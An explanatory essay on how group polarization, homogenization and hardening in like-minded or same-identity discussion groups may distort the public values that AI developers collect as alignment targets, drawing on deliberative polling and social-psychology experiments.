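# Does discussion within like-minded groups distort the values it is meant to elicit for AI?

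## How values are elicited through group discussion, and what a shift looks like

AI developers have to decide how their systems behave, including which requests a chatbot refuses, how it answers political questions, and what a software agent may do without asking first. Some developers put these questions to the public, and a few ask people to discuss them in small groups before answering. The organisers then turn what the groups said into an *alignment target*, the statement of values, rules or preferences that a developer trains an AI system to follow or tests it against.

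Since the 1960s, social psychologists have reported that when people who lean the same way discuss a question, the group's average view often moves further in that direction, an effect they call *group polarization*. An alignment target built on such a discussion might therefore record both what the participants value and how ninety minutes of talking with like-minded people changed their answers.

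Large companies have begun to sponsor such exercises. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that Meta held in November 2025 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and firms including Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, considered how people should use AI agents and where the value in them lies. Developers can also consult the public without discussion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted changes where the two differed. A group cannot sway people who answer a survey, but they also do not hear objections they had not thought of, and hearing those is much of the reason to hold a discussion.

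In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) make an ambitious case for discussion. They want powerful AI to follow people's final, deliberate judgments about the future, and they propose tools for collecting those judgments on a large scale. (They use "alignment target" more broadly, to mean the whole distribution of futures a system aims to create.) Their proposal depends on participants reaching judgments through discussion that are still their own.

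### From conversation to AI system

A written ruleset is the easiest form to inspect. In Constitutional AI, the best-known method of this type, a developer writes a plain-text document of principles and trains the model on it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of training. The model first learns from responses revised to fit excerpts of the document. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where feedback on its answers is based on the document instead of human ratings. A group's conclusions enter such a system as sentences, like the 38 chatbot rules that *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) drew from eight focus groups.

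Preference data express values less openly, because people pick the better of two outputs without having to state the value behind the choice. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of output they picked, and as Beltoft and colleagues point out, the model inherits the biases of whoever made the comparisons. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, describes a Montréal project in which workshops helped set the criteria for individual choices. In workshops and interviews, residents produced 634 concepts about fair public space, which the project reduced to six criteria, such as safety and accessibility. Eighteen people then individually compared pairs of generated street scenes against those criteria, and the project used 35,510 of the comparisons to tune an image model.

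A benchmark changes how developers score a model without changing the model itself. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues ran hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed what makes an image of something like a guide cane or a Kasavu saree acceptable. The researchers turned the discussions into lists of yes-or-no criteria and had a multimodal language model apply them to new images. Any developer who later trains a model to score better on such a test is training it toward what those workshops concluded.

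All of these routes require someone to convert talk into text or labels, and a group's verdict may differ from its members' combined opinions. In a second Montréal project that Mushkani reports, residents rated street images alone, discussed them in small groups, and then recorded a collective rating. The collective ratings were not simple averages of the individual ones. In several cases, the discussion had led people to interpret a criterion differently or notice other things in the image. This difference could be detected only because the project had collected individual ratings before the discussion.

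### Deliberation and the Deliberative Poll

*Deliberation* means organised discussion in which people exchange and weigh reasons for and against the options. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues set out four conditions for it: participants share relevant arguments and information, the arguments do not all come from one side, people respond to what others say, and they reconsider their own position with an open mind. They place deliberation at the high end of a continuum and most everyday conversation near the bottom, because people mostly talk politics with others like themselves, know little about policy, and avoid the few things they disagree on. Deliberation in this sense does not require a vote or a consensus.

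The condition that a group hear arguments from more than one side is hard to meet when all its members agree. Even if they are open-minded, there may be nobody in the room to put the opposing case. An organiser can supply it from outside, and the best-known procedure for doing so is the *Deliberative Poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated in 1988. Its organisers count more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

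The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how a deliberative poll works. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of the population on the issues. They then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and develop questions, which they put to experts and political leaders with opposing views. At the end, they answer the original survey again. The Lab interprets the resulting changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed.

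Luskin and colleagues describe several other details that bear on how much influence a group can exert. Organisers assign people to small groups at random and pay them an honorarium, which brings in people who would not come for the topic alone. The questionnaires are anonymous, moderators discourage shows of hands and other public statements of position, and nobody asks the group to reach a decision. Online versions keep most of these features. On the Stanford platform studied in *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), rooms typically hold 5 to 12 people, and an automated moderator runs a visible queue in which each speaker gets up to 45 seconds.

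Some events add a *survey-only control*, a comparable set of people who answer the same questions twice without taking part in the discussion. Their answers still drift, because people reconsider or tick a slightly different box. In a 2022 event with 71 opinion questions, Goyal and colleagues found that the control group's answers became more spread out on only two questions and converged on nearly all the others. Without a control group, an organiser would have attributed that convergence to the discussion.

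### Like-minded groups and same-identity groups

In a *like-minded group*, which some authors call an enclave, all members start on the same side of the question. A *mixed group* includes people from both sides. Most experiments on group polarization sort people by opinion in this way. AI projects usually recruit by identity instead, forming *same-identity groups* whose members share a trait such as ethnicity, gender or disability but may hold different opinions on the question. For example, Bergman and colleagues built each group around one demographic trait and otherwise sought variety in age, income and place of residence.

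It is easy to slide from one idea to the other, and to suppose that a room full of Tamil Nadu residents, or of women, is an echo chamber. The workshops that Johnson and colleagues ran give some idea of how far that holds. Participants who shared an identity disagreed with one another about whether an image was appropriate for 33% of the images they saw. On the other two thirds they were of one mind. The same group of people, in the same hour, was thus like-minded on one item and mixed on the next. (These were judgments about pictures of canes and boats, and people may divide quite differently over moral questions.)

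Identity can also be related to opinion. In Montréal, Mushkani found that self-identified groups rated the same streets differently, so recruiting by identity can narrow the range of views in a discussion group. How much it narrows the range depends on the question, and the only way to find out is to ask each member privately before the discussion starts.

A demographically varied group may also be entirely like-minded, and random assignment does not guarantee a mix of views when opinion is lopsided. If nine people in ten favour a rule, about 35% of randomly drawn groups of ten will contain only people who favour it (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). Many plausible rules for a chatbot, such as a rule against inventing facts, might well have that much support.

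### What can change

Discussion can change a group's average view, the spread of its members' views, how those views rank relative to one another, and how confident members are in them. Any of these can change without the others.

For the average, Luskin and colleagues place every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and define polarization as

P = (A₂ − A₁) × S

where A₁ and A₂ are the group's mean before and after discussion, and S is +1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. Multiplying by S makes the sign mean the same thing on both sides of the issue. A positive P is group polarization, movement toward the extreme the group already leaned to. A negative P is *moderation*, movement away from that extreme. P is undefined for a group that starts at exactly 0.5, since neither extreme is nearer.

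The definition can be misleading because P measures movement relative to the starting side, not how extreme the final view is. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 has P = −0.5 and counts as moderating, although it finished much closer to an extreme than it began.

For the spread, the same authors subtract the standard deviation after discussion from the standard deviation before it:

H = s₁ − s₂

A positive H indicates *homogenization*, a fall in the spread of views within a group. Its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when a group starts evenly split between 0 and 1 and ends in complete agreement. (This maximum implies that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of members, n, not n − 1.) Luskin and colleagues give the example of twenty people spread between 0.2 and 1. If one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9, the average stays the same but the standard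 deviation falls from 0.245 to 0.230, so H is 0.015.

Homogenization can change an alignment target even without polarization. When Johnson and colleagues wrote their rubrics, they left out criteria on which participants sharply disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may carry red reflective tape. Under such a policy, if discussion merely leads dissenters to agree with the majority, researchers will keep a criterion they would otherwise have dropped.

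Goyal and colleagues argue that a group's mean and standard deviation miss how its members' views change relative to one another. When views converge, everyone may have moved toward the middle by the same proportion, or some sceptics may have become supporters while some supporters developed doubts. The overall distribution can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the researchers use Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which compares people in pairs. A pair scores +1 if the person who gave the higher rating before discussion also gives the higher one afterwards, and −1 if the two have swapped places; τ is the average score over all pairs. It stays at 1 if everyone moves up by the same amount or everyone's distance from the mean shrinks by the same fraction, and it falls as more pairs swap places. The researchers think this reordering may be a sign that people responded to the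 arguments, whereas movement that keeps people in the same order would fit conformity. They also warn that random noise in survey answers reorders people too, so τ from a discussion means little until it is compared with the τ of a control group.

None of the three measures captures certainty. Someone may rate a rule at 0.8 both before and after a discussion, but go in willing to drop it and come out determined to keep it. *Hardening* is a rise in how certain people are of a view, or in how unwilling they are to trade it off, whether or not the view itself changes. Luskin and colleagues recognise the underlying point when they separate an attitude from the beliefs that support it. Two people can hold the same position even if one has well-developed reasons for it and the other has almost none.

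To detect hardening, organisers have to ask about it separately, and few preference datasets have a place to record the answer. The Montréal image project offered a neutral option, and in an evaluation workshop after training, residents chose it in 52.4% of 2,100 comparisons. But the tuning method needed a winner for every pair, so Mushkani trained only on the comparisons that had one. In a project set up like that, a discussion that made people more certain of their views would turn some neutral answers into training labels, strengthening the training signal about values that had not changed.

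### Five people and one rule

Suppose five people consider a proposed rule that a chatbot should never recommend a political party. Each person privately rates the rule from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). They discuss it for an hour, and then each rates it again.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
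| Dev | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Eve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Nobody starts out opposed, although Ana is neutral, so the group is close to like-minded. The mean rises from 0.64 to 0.76. Because the group began above 0.5, S is +1 and P is 0.12. The standard deviation falls from about 0.10 to about 0.05, so H is about 0.05. By these measures the group has both polarized and homogenized.

None of the ten pairs among these five people swaps order, but five pairs are tied in one of the two surveys. For example, Ana was below Ben before and level with him after, while Ben and Chloe began level and then separated. If ties count as zero, τ is 5/10, or 0.5. Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's ratings. They use the same number for that person in both surveys, so two people who match each other both times never register as having swapped. For these five people, their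 method could return anything from 0 to 1, depending on the random numbers. This randomness largely averages out over thousands of respondents, but for a single small group on a coarse scale, it is safer to count the reversals directly.

Looking at the order of participants' ratings can distinguish quite different discussions that end with the same set of ratings. If the same final ratings belonged to different people, with Ana, Ben and Chloe at 0.8 and Dev and Eve at 0.7, the mean, standard deviation, P and H would not change, but six of the ten pairs would have reversed. Eve, who began as the rule's strongest supporter, would rate it slightly lower than before, and Ana, who began neutral, would now rate it higher than Eve does.

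Even so, nobody could tell from the ratings in either version whether the group learned or conformed. Eve may have described how a chatbot's casual recommendation could reach millions of voters in the same week, a point that was new to the others and that they would still find persuasive a month later. Or she may have spoken first and with confidence, and the others, seeing which way the group was leaning, agreed to avoid an argument. Reversals would not settle the question, since people can change places by deferring to a forceful speaker as well as by weighing what the speaker said.

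Ideally, the ratings would be compared with each person's *full-consideration attitude*, the view that person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Luskin and colleagues use this idea as a reference point and accept that no one can observe it. If the five people would average 0.80 on full consideration, the discussion cut the group's distance from that view from 0.16 to 0.04. If they would average 0.60, the discussion increased the distance from 0.04 to 0.16, and a developer who wrote the rule into a model based on the second survey would have done better to use the first.

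## Why discussion among like-minded people might move their views

The five people who rated the chatbot rule might simply have split their differences. Suppose each of them hears the other ratings, gives all five equal weight and adopts the average. Everyone ends at 0.64, which is the mean the group began with. If they go only halfway, Ana ends at 0.57 and Eve at 0.72, and the mean is still 0.64. More generally, when each person moves a fraction w of the way toward the group's mean M,

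new rating = (1 − w) × old rating + w × M

the mean does not change, and the standard deviation falls to 1 − w times its old value. Averaging with equal weights therefore produces homogenization and no group polarization. Any explanation of polarization has to add something to it.

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed repeated averaging as a model of how groups reach consensus. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, point out that averaging cannot produce views more extreme than anyone held at the start, yet experimenters have repeatedly seen discussions end with such views. According to Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, groups also don't reliably settle on their mean when nothing is pushing them toward an extreme. Equal averaging is therefore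 a baseline for comparison but describes most real groups poorly.

The smallest change to the model is to give some people more influence than others. The sociologist Noah Friedkin argues in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999) that unequal influence makes shifts in a group's mean ubiquitous. Suppose Dev and Eve, the rule's warmest supporters, keep their positions while the other three adopt the original mean of 0.64. The group's mean rises to 0.684, so the group has polarized without anyone hearing a new argument. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their positions while Dev and Eve adopt the original mean, the group's mean falls to 0.596. Unequal influence can push a group either way, so it explains regular polarization only if people with stronger views are also harder to move.

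People with more extreme views are plausibly harder to sway, since someone near the middle of a scale may be there because they have hardly thought about the question. The simulation in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* produces polarization from only this assumption and the averaging of opinions. It also shows that asking people to choose among a few categories, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", inflates the apparent increase in extremity.

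Mixed groups can also polarize when a dissenter moves toward neutral, which is easy to mistake for polarization among like-minded people. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization* (1973), give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If the person at −2 moves to 0 and nobody else changes, the group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2. The group has polarized, although its members are now closer to neutral on average (2 points away instead of 2.5). Most of the early experiments they reviewed probably included such minorities. This mechanism can't explain polarization in groups where everyone starts on the same side, so for those groups they looked to the arguments members exchange.

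### Persuasive arguments

In the 1970s the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed that idea into persuasive arguments theory. People lean toward a side because they know more or better arguments for it. Members of a like-minded group lean the same way but often for different reasons, so when they talk, each hears new support for the view they already hold.

For example, suppose a person's lean towards a rule is the share of the arguments they know that favour it, with every argument counting equally. Four people each know two arguments for the rule that none of the others know, and all four know the same single argument against it.

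| Situation | For | Against | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member before discussion | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| After the four pool their arguments | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| If all four had known the same two arguments for | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| After pooling, plus a briefing with seven missing counterarguments | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Averaging would leave these people at 2/3, since they all start there. Pooling takes them to 8/9, so P is about 0.22. Nobody gave in to pressure or reasoned badly, and each member could give six new arguments for the change. If they had all started with the same two arguments, they would have learned nothing new from one another and had no reason to move. With the briefing, they would have ended up neutral. Any change in their views came from the arguments they encountered, which depended on the organiser's choice of guests and reading material.

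A group's views can also shift when members keep their doubts to themselves. Suppose each of the four knows a different argument against the rule. If they share everything, they all end up with eight arguments for and four against, and the lean stays at 2/3. If they each withhold their argument against, they all end up with eight arguments for and only their own against, and the lean rises to 8/9. In Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes this kind of silence in groups choosing between candidates, where members shared favorable information about the eventual winner and held back unfavorable information.

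People can leave out evidence without being dishonest. Assaad and colleagues simulated 50 agents who shared only the piece of evidence they found most convincing, as a considerate speaker with limited time might. Their beliefs never converged, whereas agents who shared evidence at random reached a consensus. Once an agent had only like-minded neighbours, it seldom received evidence that could change its belief.

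Counting arguments is a simplification. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected how far people shifted. A version of the theory that only averages the arguments' weights did not account for the effect of number. So someone who knows eight arguments for and four against may lean further than someone who knows two for and one against, though the ratio is the same.

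Pooling arguments can also make a group more accurate. Assaad and colleagues reason that if a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to exist than equally strong evidence against it. People who have each seen some of the evidence will therefore tend to lean toward the correct view, and should lean further toward it when they combine what they know. They tested this in a simulated world that allowed three pieces of evidence on each side, all equally strong. Over 800 runs, groups usually moved further in the direction they had started, even though every agent updated its beliefs by the rules of probability.

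This defence applies to claims of fact, and it assumes that what the members know is a fair sample of the evidence. That assumption fails if an organiser invites people because they favour a rule, since their shared lean then reflects how they were chosen. The same problem can arise without an organiser if people seek out others who agree with them. In the model in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2018), a preference for like-minded company is enough to give people lopsided sets of arguments, even if they judge each argument fairly. In *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation* (2024), Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues found that their simulated population split into two opposed camps only when people had that preference.

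### Social comparison

A rival theory holds that people want to look good, to others and to themselves. Someone who takes pride in being wary of political influence may rate the chatbot rule at 0.7 and think that is a firm stand. If they learn that others in the group chose 0.8, they raise their own rating so that they don't seem less wary than the rest. Under this theory, people don't need to hear arguments to change their ratings, so a list of the other members' ratings should have the same effect as an hour's discussion.

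Burnstein and Vinokur tested that prediction in 1975. According to *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2026), they found that people who learned what others had chosen changed their own choice only if they also wrote down arguments about the decision. Other people's choices seem to have mattered because they led people to think about the possible reasons behind them. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice* reports two experiments with 122 students that support a similar explanation, that people admire extreme choices because such choices imply that the person who made them has good reasons.

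Evenly divided groups allow a sharper test. Social comparison implies that two opposed camps will move further apart, as each tries to live up to its own values, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they will move closer together. Suppose two supporters of a rule each know two different arguments for it and both know the same one against, while two opponents each know two different arguments against it and both know the same one for. Together they know five arguments on each side. If people's support matches the share of arguments they know that favor the rule, discussion should lower the supporters from 2/3 to 1/2 and raise the opponents from 1/3 to 1/2. Vinokur and Burnstein tested evenly divided groups in two experiments with 455 students, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), and the camps moved much closer together. The groups' overall means still polarized,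 but by much less. The convergence was weaker on popular topics, where people had presumably already heard the other side's arguments.

Burnstein and Vinokur had argued a year earlier in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. The experiments on divided groups could not settle this for like-minded groups, where both theories predict the same movement. Gabbay and colleagues describe social comparison and persuasive arguments as the most widely accepted causes of group polarization.

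### Belonging to a group

According to self-categorization theory, when people think of themselves more as members of a group than as individuals, they adopt what they take to be the group's typical view. They define that view partly by contrast with outsiders. If the outsiders are permissive, the typical view will seem stricter than the group's actual average, and members who move toward it will polarize.

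The same people should therefore shift in different directions depending on whom they compare themselves with, which neither of the other theories predicts. Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson tested this in 1990 with dilemmas about risk. They predicted that a group would move toward caution when it faced risk-taking outsiders, toward risk when it faced cautious ones, and toward its own mean when it fell between the two. Their results supported the theory. This effect could matter a good deal for same-identity groups, because participants who know why they were invited may speak for the group even on questions where its members disagree.

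People may also grow attached to whoever they are talking to. Ferreira and colleagues tried to separate this attachment from persuasion and comparison in an experiment with 240 people in Lyon. They randomly assigned people to positions from rich to poor in groups of five and asked them to rank seven ways of dividing money. The most unequal division gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50. The most equal gave everyone €11 but cost the group €5 in total.

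Participants first ranked the options privately. Then 175 of them discussed the options in a ten-minute text chat, while the other 65 saw what their group had chosen and wrote a short essay alone. Everyone ranked the options again, and once more after moving to a new group they had never talked to. The researchers attributed any shift among the essay writers to comparing their views with the group's, since nobody had argued with them. They attributed any part of the chat groups' shift that disappeared in the new group to attachment to the old one, and the rest to persuasion.

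Discussion made people more egalitarian, by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 0.09 of that shift disappeared in the new group. The estimates for persuasion and comparison were about 0.05 each. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, but their sum was. The effects differed greatly by position. Rich participants, who lost money from equality, shifted by 0.31, but 0.23 of that disappeared when the group changed. The member in the middle, who received €11 regardless of the outcome, shifted by 0.21, and nearly all of that remained.

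The subtraction depends on assumptions that the researchers acknowledge. A rich participant might have reverted because the new group had not yet made the case for sharing, and that would still be an effect of persuasion. The groups were also far from like-minded. Still, a survey of the rich participants straight after the chat would have recorded a change of view that most of them did not carry into the next round.

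### Agreement, confidence and hardening

People who are unsure of a view tend to hedge it. If others agree with them, they may feel safe enough to drop the hedge, even if they hear no new reasons and aren't trying to outdo anyone. Robert Baron and colleagues tested this explanation in four studies, reported in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996). In one, dental patients rated the comfort of the dental chair more extremely after another patient or the dentist had agreed with them. In another, agreement made people more confident and led them to give more to charity.

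The researchers' statistical analysis was consistent with agreement making people more confident, and confidence making their views more extreme, but one result fits this explanation less well. Agreement affected confidence more when people had seen the material only briefly. If agreement affected extremity only through confidence, its effect on extremity should also have been larger in those cases, but it was not.

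People can reasonably grow more confident when others agree with them. Suppose a factual question has two equally likely answers, and people get it right 60% of the time, independently of one another. If five of them give the same answer, the chance that it is correct is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 88%. But if an organiser picked the other four because they agreed with the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance is still 60%. Members of a like-minded group may easily forget that they were brought together because they agree, and so treat their agreement as evidence.

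Repeating an opinion can also make it more extreme. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies that support this idea. If so, the members who state their view most often should shift their views the most, whatever the others say.

The corroboration account most directly predicts that views will harden without moving. Confidence rises first, and the rating may not change, especially if it is already at the top of the scale. Persuasive arguments can have the same effect if discussion adds them in the same proportion a person already held. Someone who goes from two arguments for and one against to eight for and four against has the same lean, with four times as many arguments behind it. Luskin and colleagues similarly allow that good discussion may leave people who were already close to their full-consideration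 attitude where they were, but with better reasons. Social comparison and self-categorization mainly explain movement. Under these theories, a member who already holds the admired or typical position has no reason to go further, though finding that others share it may well make that person more certain.

### Like-minded groups that do not shift

Read strongly, persuasive arguments theory implies that a like-minded group will polarize whenever its members have different arguments to share, and social comparison theory implies that it will whenever one direction is more admired. Gabbay and colleagues found groups that did not polarize as these readings predict. They had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on whether the favourite in an American football game would win by more than a set margin. All three members of each group backed the same side of the bet, but only groups backing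 one of the two sides moved toward larger bets.

Their explanation is that people bet in dollars but argue about probabilities, and the two scales do not line up. They derive the best bet, w, for someone who thinks the chance of winning it is p:

w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p))

where α measures how much the person dislikes risk. With the researchers' value of 0.067 for α, bets of $3, $7 and $11 correspond to probabilities of about 0.68, 0.80 and 0.86. The dollar amounts are evenly spaced, but in the terms of the argument, the middle bettor is much closer to the boldest one. Those two can easily form a majority. In the researchers' simplest model the group settles midway between them, at $9, when the average was $7.

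They explain the one-sidedness by supposing that people discuss an easier question, namely which team will win. On that question, the positions of people backing the underdog are more evenly spaced, so there is less to draw the middle member toward the extreme. A group discussing a chatbot rule could polarize in the same way if the people at 0.7 and 0.9 sounded more alike than the people at 0.5 and 0.7.

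### Social dynamics and weighing the merits

All these theories try to explain why discussion polarizes, but Luskin and colleagues doubt that good discussion regularly does. They describe two broad ways discussion can change people's views. The first, *social dynamics*, includes seeking approval, avoiding disagreement and deferring to confident speakers. They expect it to regularly produce homogenization, polarization and what they call domination, a shift toward the views of the group's male, richer or better-educated members. The second, *weighing the merits*, means considering the arguments and evidence with an open mind. They expect it to bring people closer to the views they would hold after full consideration.

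Whether weighing the merits moves a group toward or away from the neutral point depends on how ordinary life has already shaped its members' views. *Centrifugal* forces, such as social inequality, living among similar people and choosing congenial news, push people away from neutral. *Centripetal* forces, mostly ignorance and lack of interest, keep people near neutral on questions they would care about if they thought about them. Weighing the merits should undo either effect. If one-sided news has pushed a group to 0.8, but its members would average 0.65 on full consideration, the group should moderate. If a group is at 0.55 because nobody has thought about the question, but its members would average 0.75 on full consideration, it should polarize.

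The theory also predicts that, across many groups and issues, roughly half the groups should polarize and half should moderate if the outside forces are about equally strong, so the average shift should be near zero. The researchers use this as a "rough diagnostic". A large average shift toward the extreme suggests that social dynamics dominated, and an average near zero suggests that people weighed the merits. The 21 Deliberative Polls they analysed had averages near zero, so they conclude that the discussions were probably quite deliberative.

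The argument-pool example does not fit neatly under either mechanism. The four people weighed everything they heard, yet they went from 2/3 to 8/9 because the group had only one argument against. Luskin and colleagues can reply that the group was not deliberating, since their definition requires arguments from more than one side, and they agree that deliberation works better with varied company and balanced information. But then a large shift has at least two possible causes, social pressure and a shortage of opposing arguments.

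### What a small average shift can show

The inference from a small shift to good deliberation is even weaker, because social pressure and reasons can cancel out within a group. Suppose a group starts at an average of 0.7 and would average 0.6 on full consideration. The arguments lower its average by 0.1, and members' wish to fit in raises it by 0.1. P is then zero, but the group is still 0.1 away from its considered view.

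Errors can also cancel between groups. If half the groups follow a forceful supporter and rise by 0.15 while the other half follow a forceful opponent and fall by 0.15, the average shift is zero and exactly half have polarized. That result would pass the polarization part of the test, even though every group followed its most forceful member. In the Deliberative Polls, group means moved by an average of 0.092 regardless of direction, but the net shift was 0.022 toward moderation, so much of the movement cancelled. The groups may have moved for good reasons, but we can't tell from the averages. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) analysed discussions in which members of each group grew more alike while the groups grew further apart, a pattern that an overall mean would hide.

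Plain conformity can also pass the polarization part of the test, because P stays at zero when group members average their views equally. Only the fall in spread would reveal it, so looking at H alongside P is a real strength of the study. Near-zero values of both make strong, uniform pressure to agree unlikely, but they are less informative about pressure that varies from group to group.

The assumption that outside forces balance is especially doubtful for questions about AI. Luskin and colleagues adopt it because they see no strong reason to think the forces on one side are much stronger across policy issues in general. But few people have spent much time thinking about what a software agent should do without asking permission. If many start near neutral for that reason, weighing the merits should move them away from neutral. Under the researchers' theory, an average shift of zero would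 then suggest that the discussion had done too little.

The researchers also propose judging how deliberative a type of event is by the amount of homogenization, polarization and domination in it. The same measures then cannot be used as evidence that deliberation avoids these effects, because a discussion that polarized would not have counted as deliberation. To avoid circular reasoning, an organiser needs separate evidence of how people reasoned, such as which arguments they heard and whether they can state the other side's case. AI projects need that evidence more than Deliberative Polls do, because the researchers' method relies on averages over 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The researchers accept that any one group may polarize or moderate however good its discussion was.

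## Laboratory and field experiments on unstructured discussion

In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stoner (1961) found that people accepted more risk as a group than alone. Psychologists had expected groups to be more moderate than their members, because studies in the 1920s and 1930s had suggested that people judged more extremely alone than together.

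### From risky choices to political attitudes

Most early studies of this "risky shift" used a questionnaire about everyday dilemmas, each with a safe option and a riskier, more rewarding one. In one, Mr. A is an engineer with a secure job and a modest salary, and a new company offers him a post that would pay more if the company survived. Participants choose the lowest chance of the company surviving at which they would advise him to move, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, or they advise him to stay. If six people choose 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9 in 10, their average is 6 in 10. If they then agree on 5 in 10, the group has made a risky shift, because it accepts worse odds than its members did on average.

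*Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) used 12 such dilemmas to test whether groups make people more cautious, make them bolder or just average their choices. The groups again took more risk. In the early studies, members also took more risk when they answered alone after the discussion, and they still did so two to six weeks later.

One popular early explanation does not easily account for that persistence. As a University of Sussex teaching handout describes it, each member feels less responsible for a group decision because no single person can be blamed if it goes badly. This would explain a bold group decision, but it is harder to see why someone answering alone weeks later would still feel protected by the group.

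In 1968 Stoner's follow-up work showed that groups moved toward risk on dilemmas where people normally favoured risk, and toward caution on others. A year later Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes and called it group polarization. They studied 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students already liked President de Gaulle and disliked Americans, and Brauer and colleagues report that discussion strengthened both attitudes. Discussion can't have just put the students in a more generous mood, because they also became cooler toward Americans. They answered alone after reaching a group answer, so the shift was more than a public compromise.

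In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop had groups of American high school students with similar racial attitudes discuss racial issues. Myers (2015) reports in *Social Psychology* that prejudice rose in the high-prejudice groups and fell in the low-prejudice groups. Sorting people by their scores can't by itself explain this widening gap, because people picked for an unusually high or low score tend to score nearer the middle the next time, which would have narrowed the gap.

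By the 1980s researchers were mostly debating what causes polarization. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg combined experiments that had tested persuasive arguments or social comparison, and concluded that both contribute, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. Because researchers had designed these experiments to produce polarization, an organiser can't use the review to estimate how often an ordinary discussion will polarize.

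Arguments seem to matter more than comparison with others when a question has a correct answer, the group wants to find it and members respond in private. Comparison seems to matter more on questions of judgment, when the group wants harmony and members respond in public. How a chatbot ought to behave is largely a question of judgment. Newly formed groups with unfamiliar tasks also tend to polarize more than established groups discussing something they know well, and a panel of strangers considering what a software agent may do without permission is a new group with a very unfamiliar task.

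Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, used this research to warn about democratic discussion. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, presents group polarization as the general rule for deliberating groups. He uses "deliberating" for nearly any group discussion, including many that would not meet Luskin and colleagues' conditions for deliberation. The early experiments also relied heavily on students, who often discussed made-up problems that had no consequences for them.

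Sunstein also expects larger shifts in groups with a strong shared identity, such as party members, than among jurors or strangers brought together for an experiment. If he is right, laboratory studies of strangers understate the shifts that could occur in the same-identity groups that AI projects recruit. One of his experiments with the decision researcher David Schkade used jurors who had no particular bond, and another used Colorado residents who shared a city and a political outlook.

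### Jury awards and the severity shift

American juries can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for the victim. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors judged a case privately, then discussed it and reached a joint verdict. A jury's dollar award was systematically higher than the median of its members' private awards, a result the researchers call a *severity shift*.

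Some of that gap could come from averaging. Suppose six jurors privately favour awards of $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million. Their median is $150,000, but the largest figure pulls their mean up to $475,000. A jury that averaged its members' figures would therefore award more than three times its median, even if nobody heard a persuasive argument. Averaging explains less well why, in 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

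The researchers attribute the shift to a *rhetorical asymmetry*, meaning that arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. A juror who wants to raise an award can say that a large company won't notice a small award, while a juror who wants to lower it has to argue for going easier on a company that has hurt somebody.

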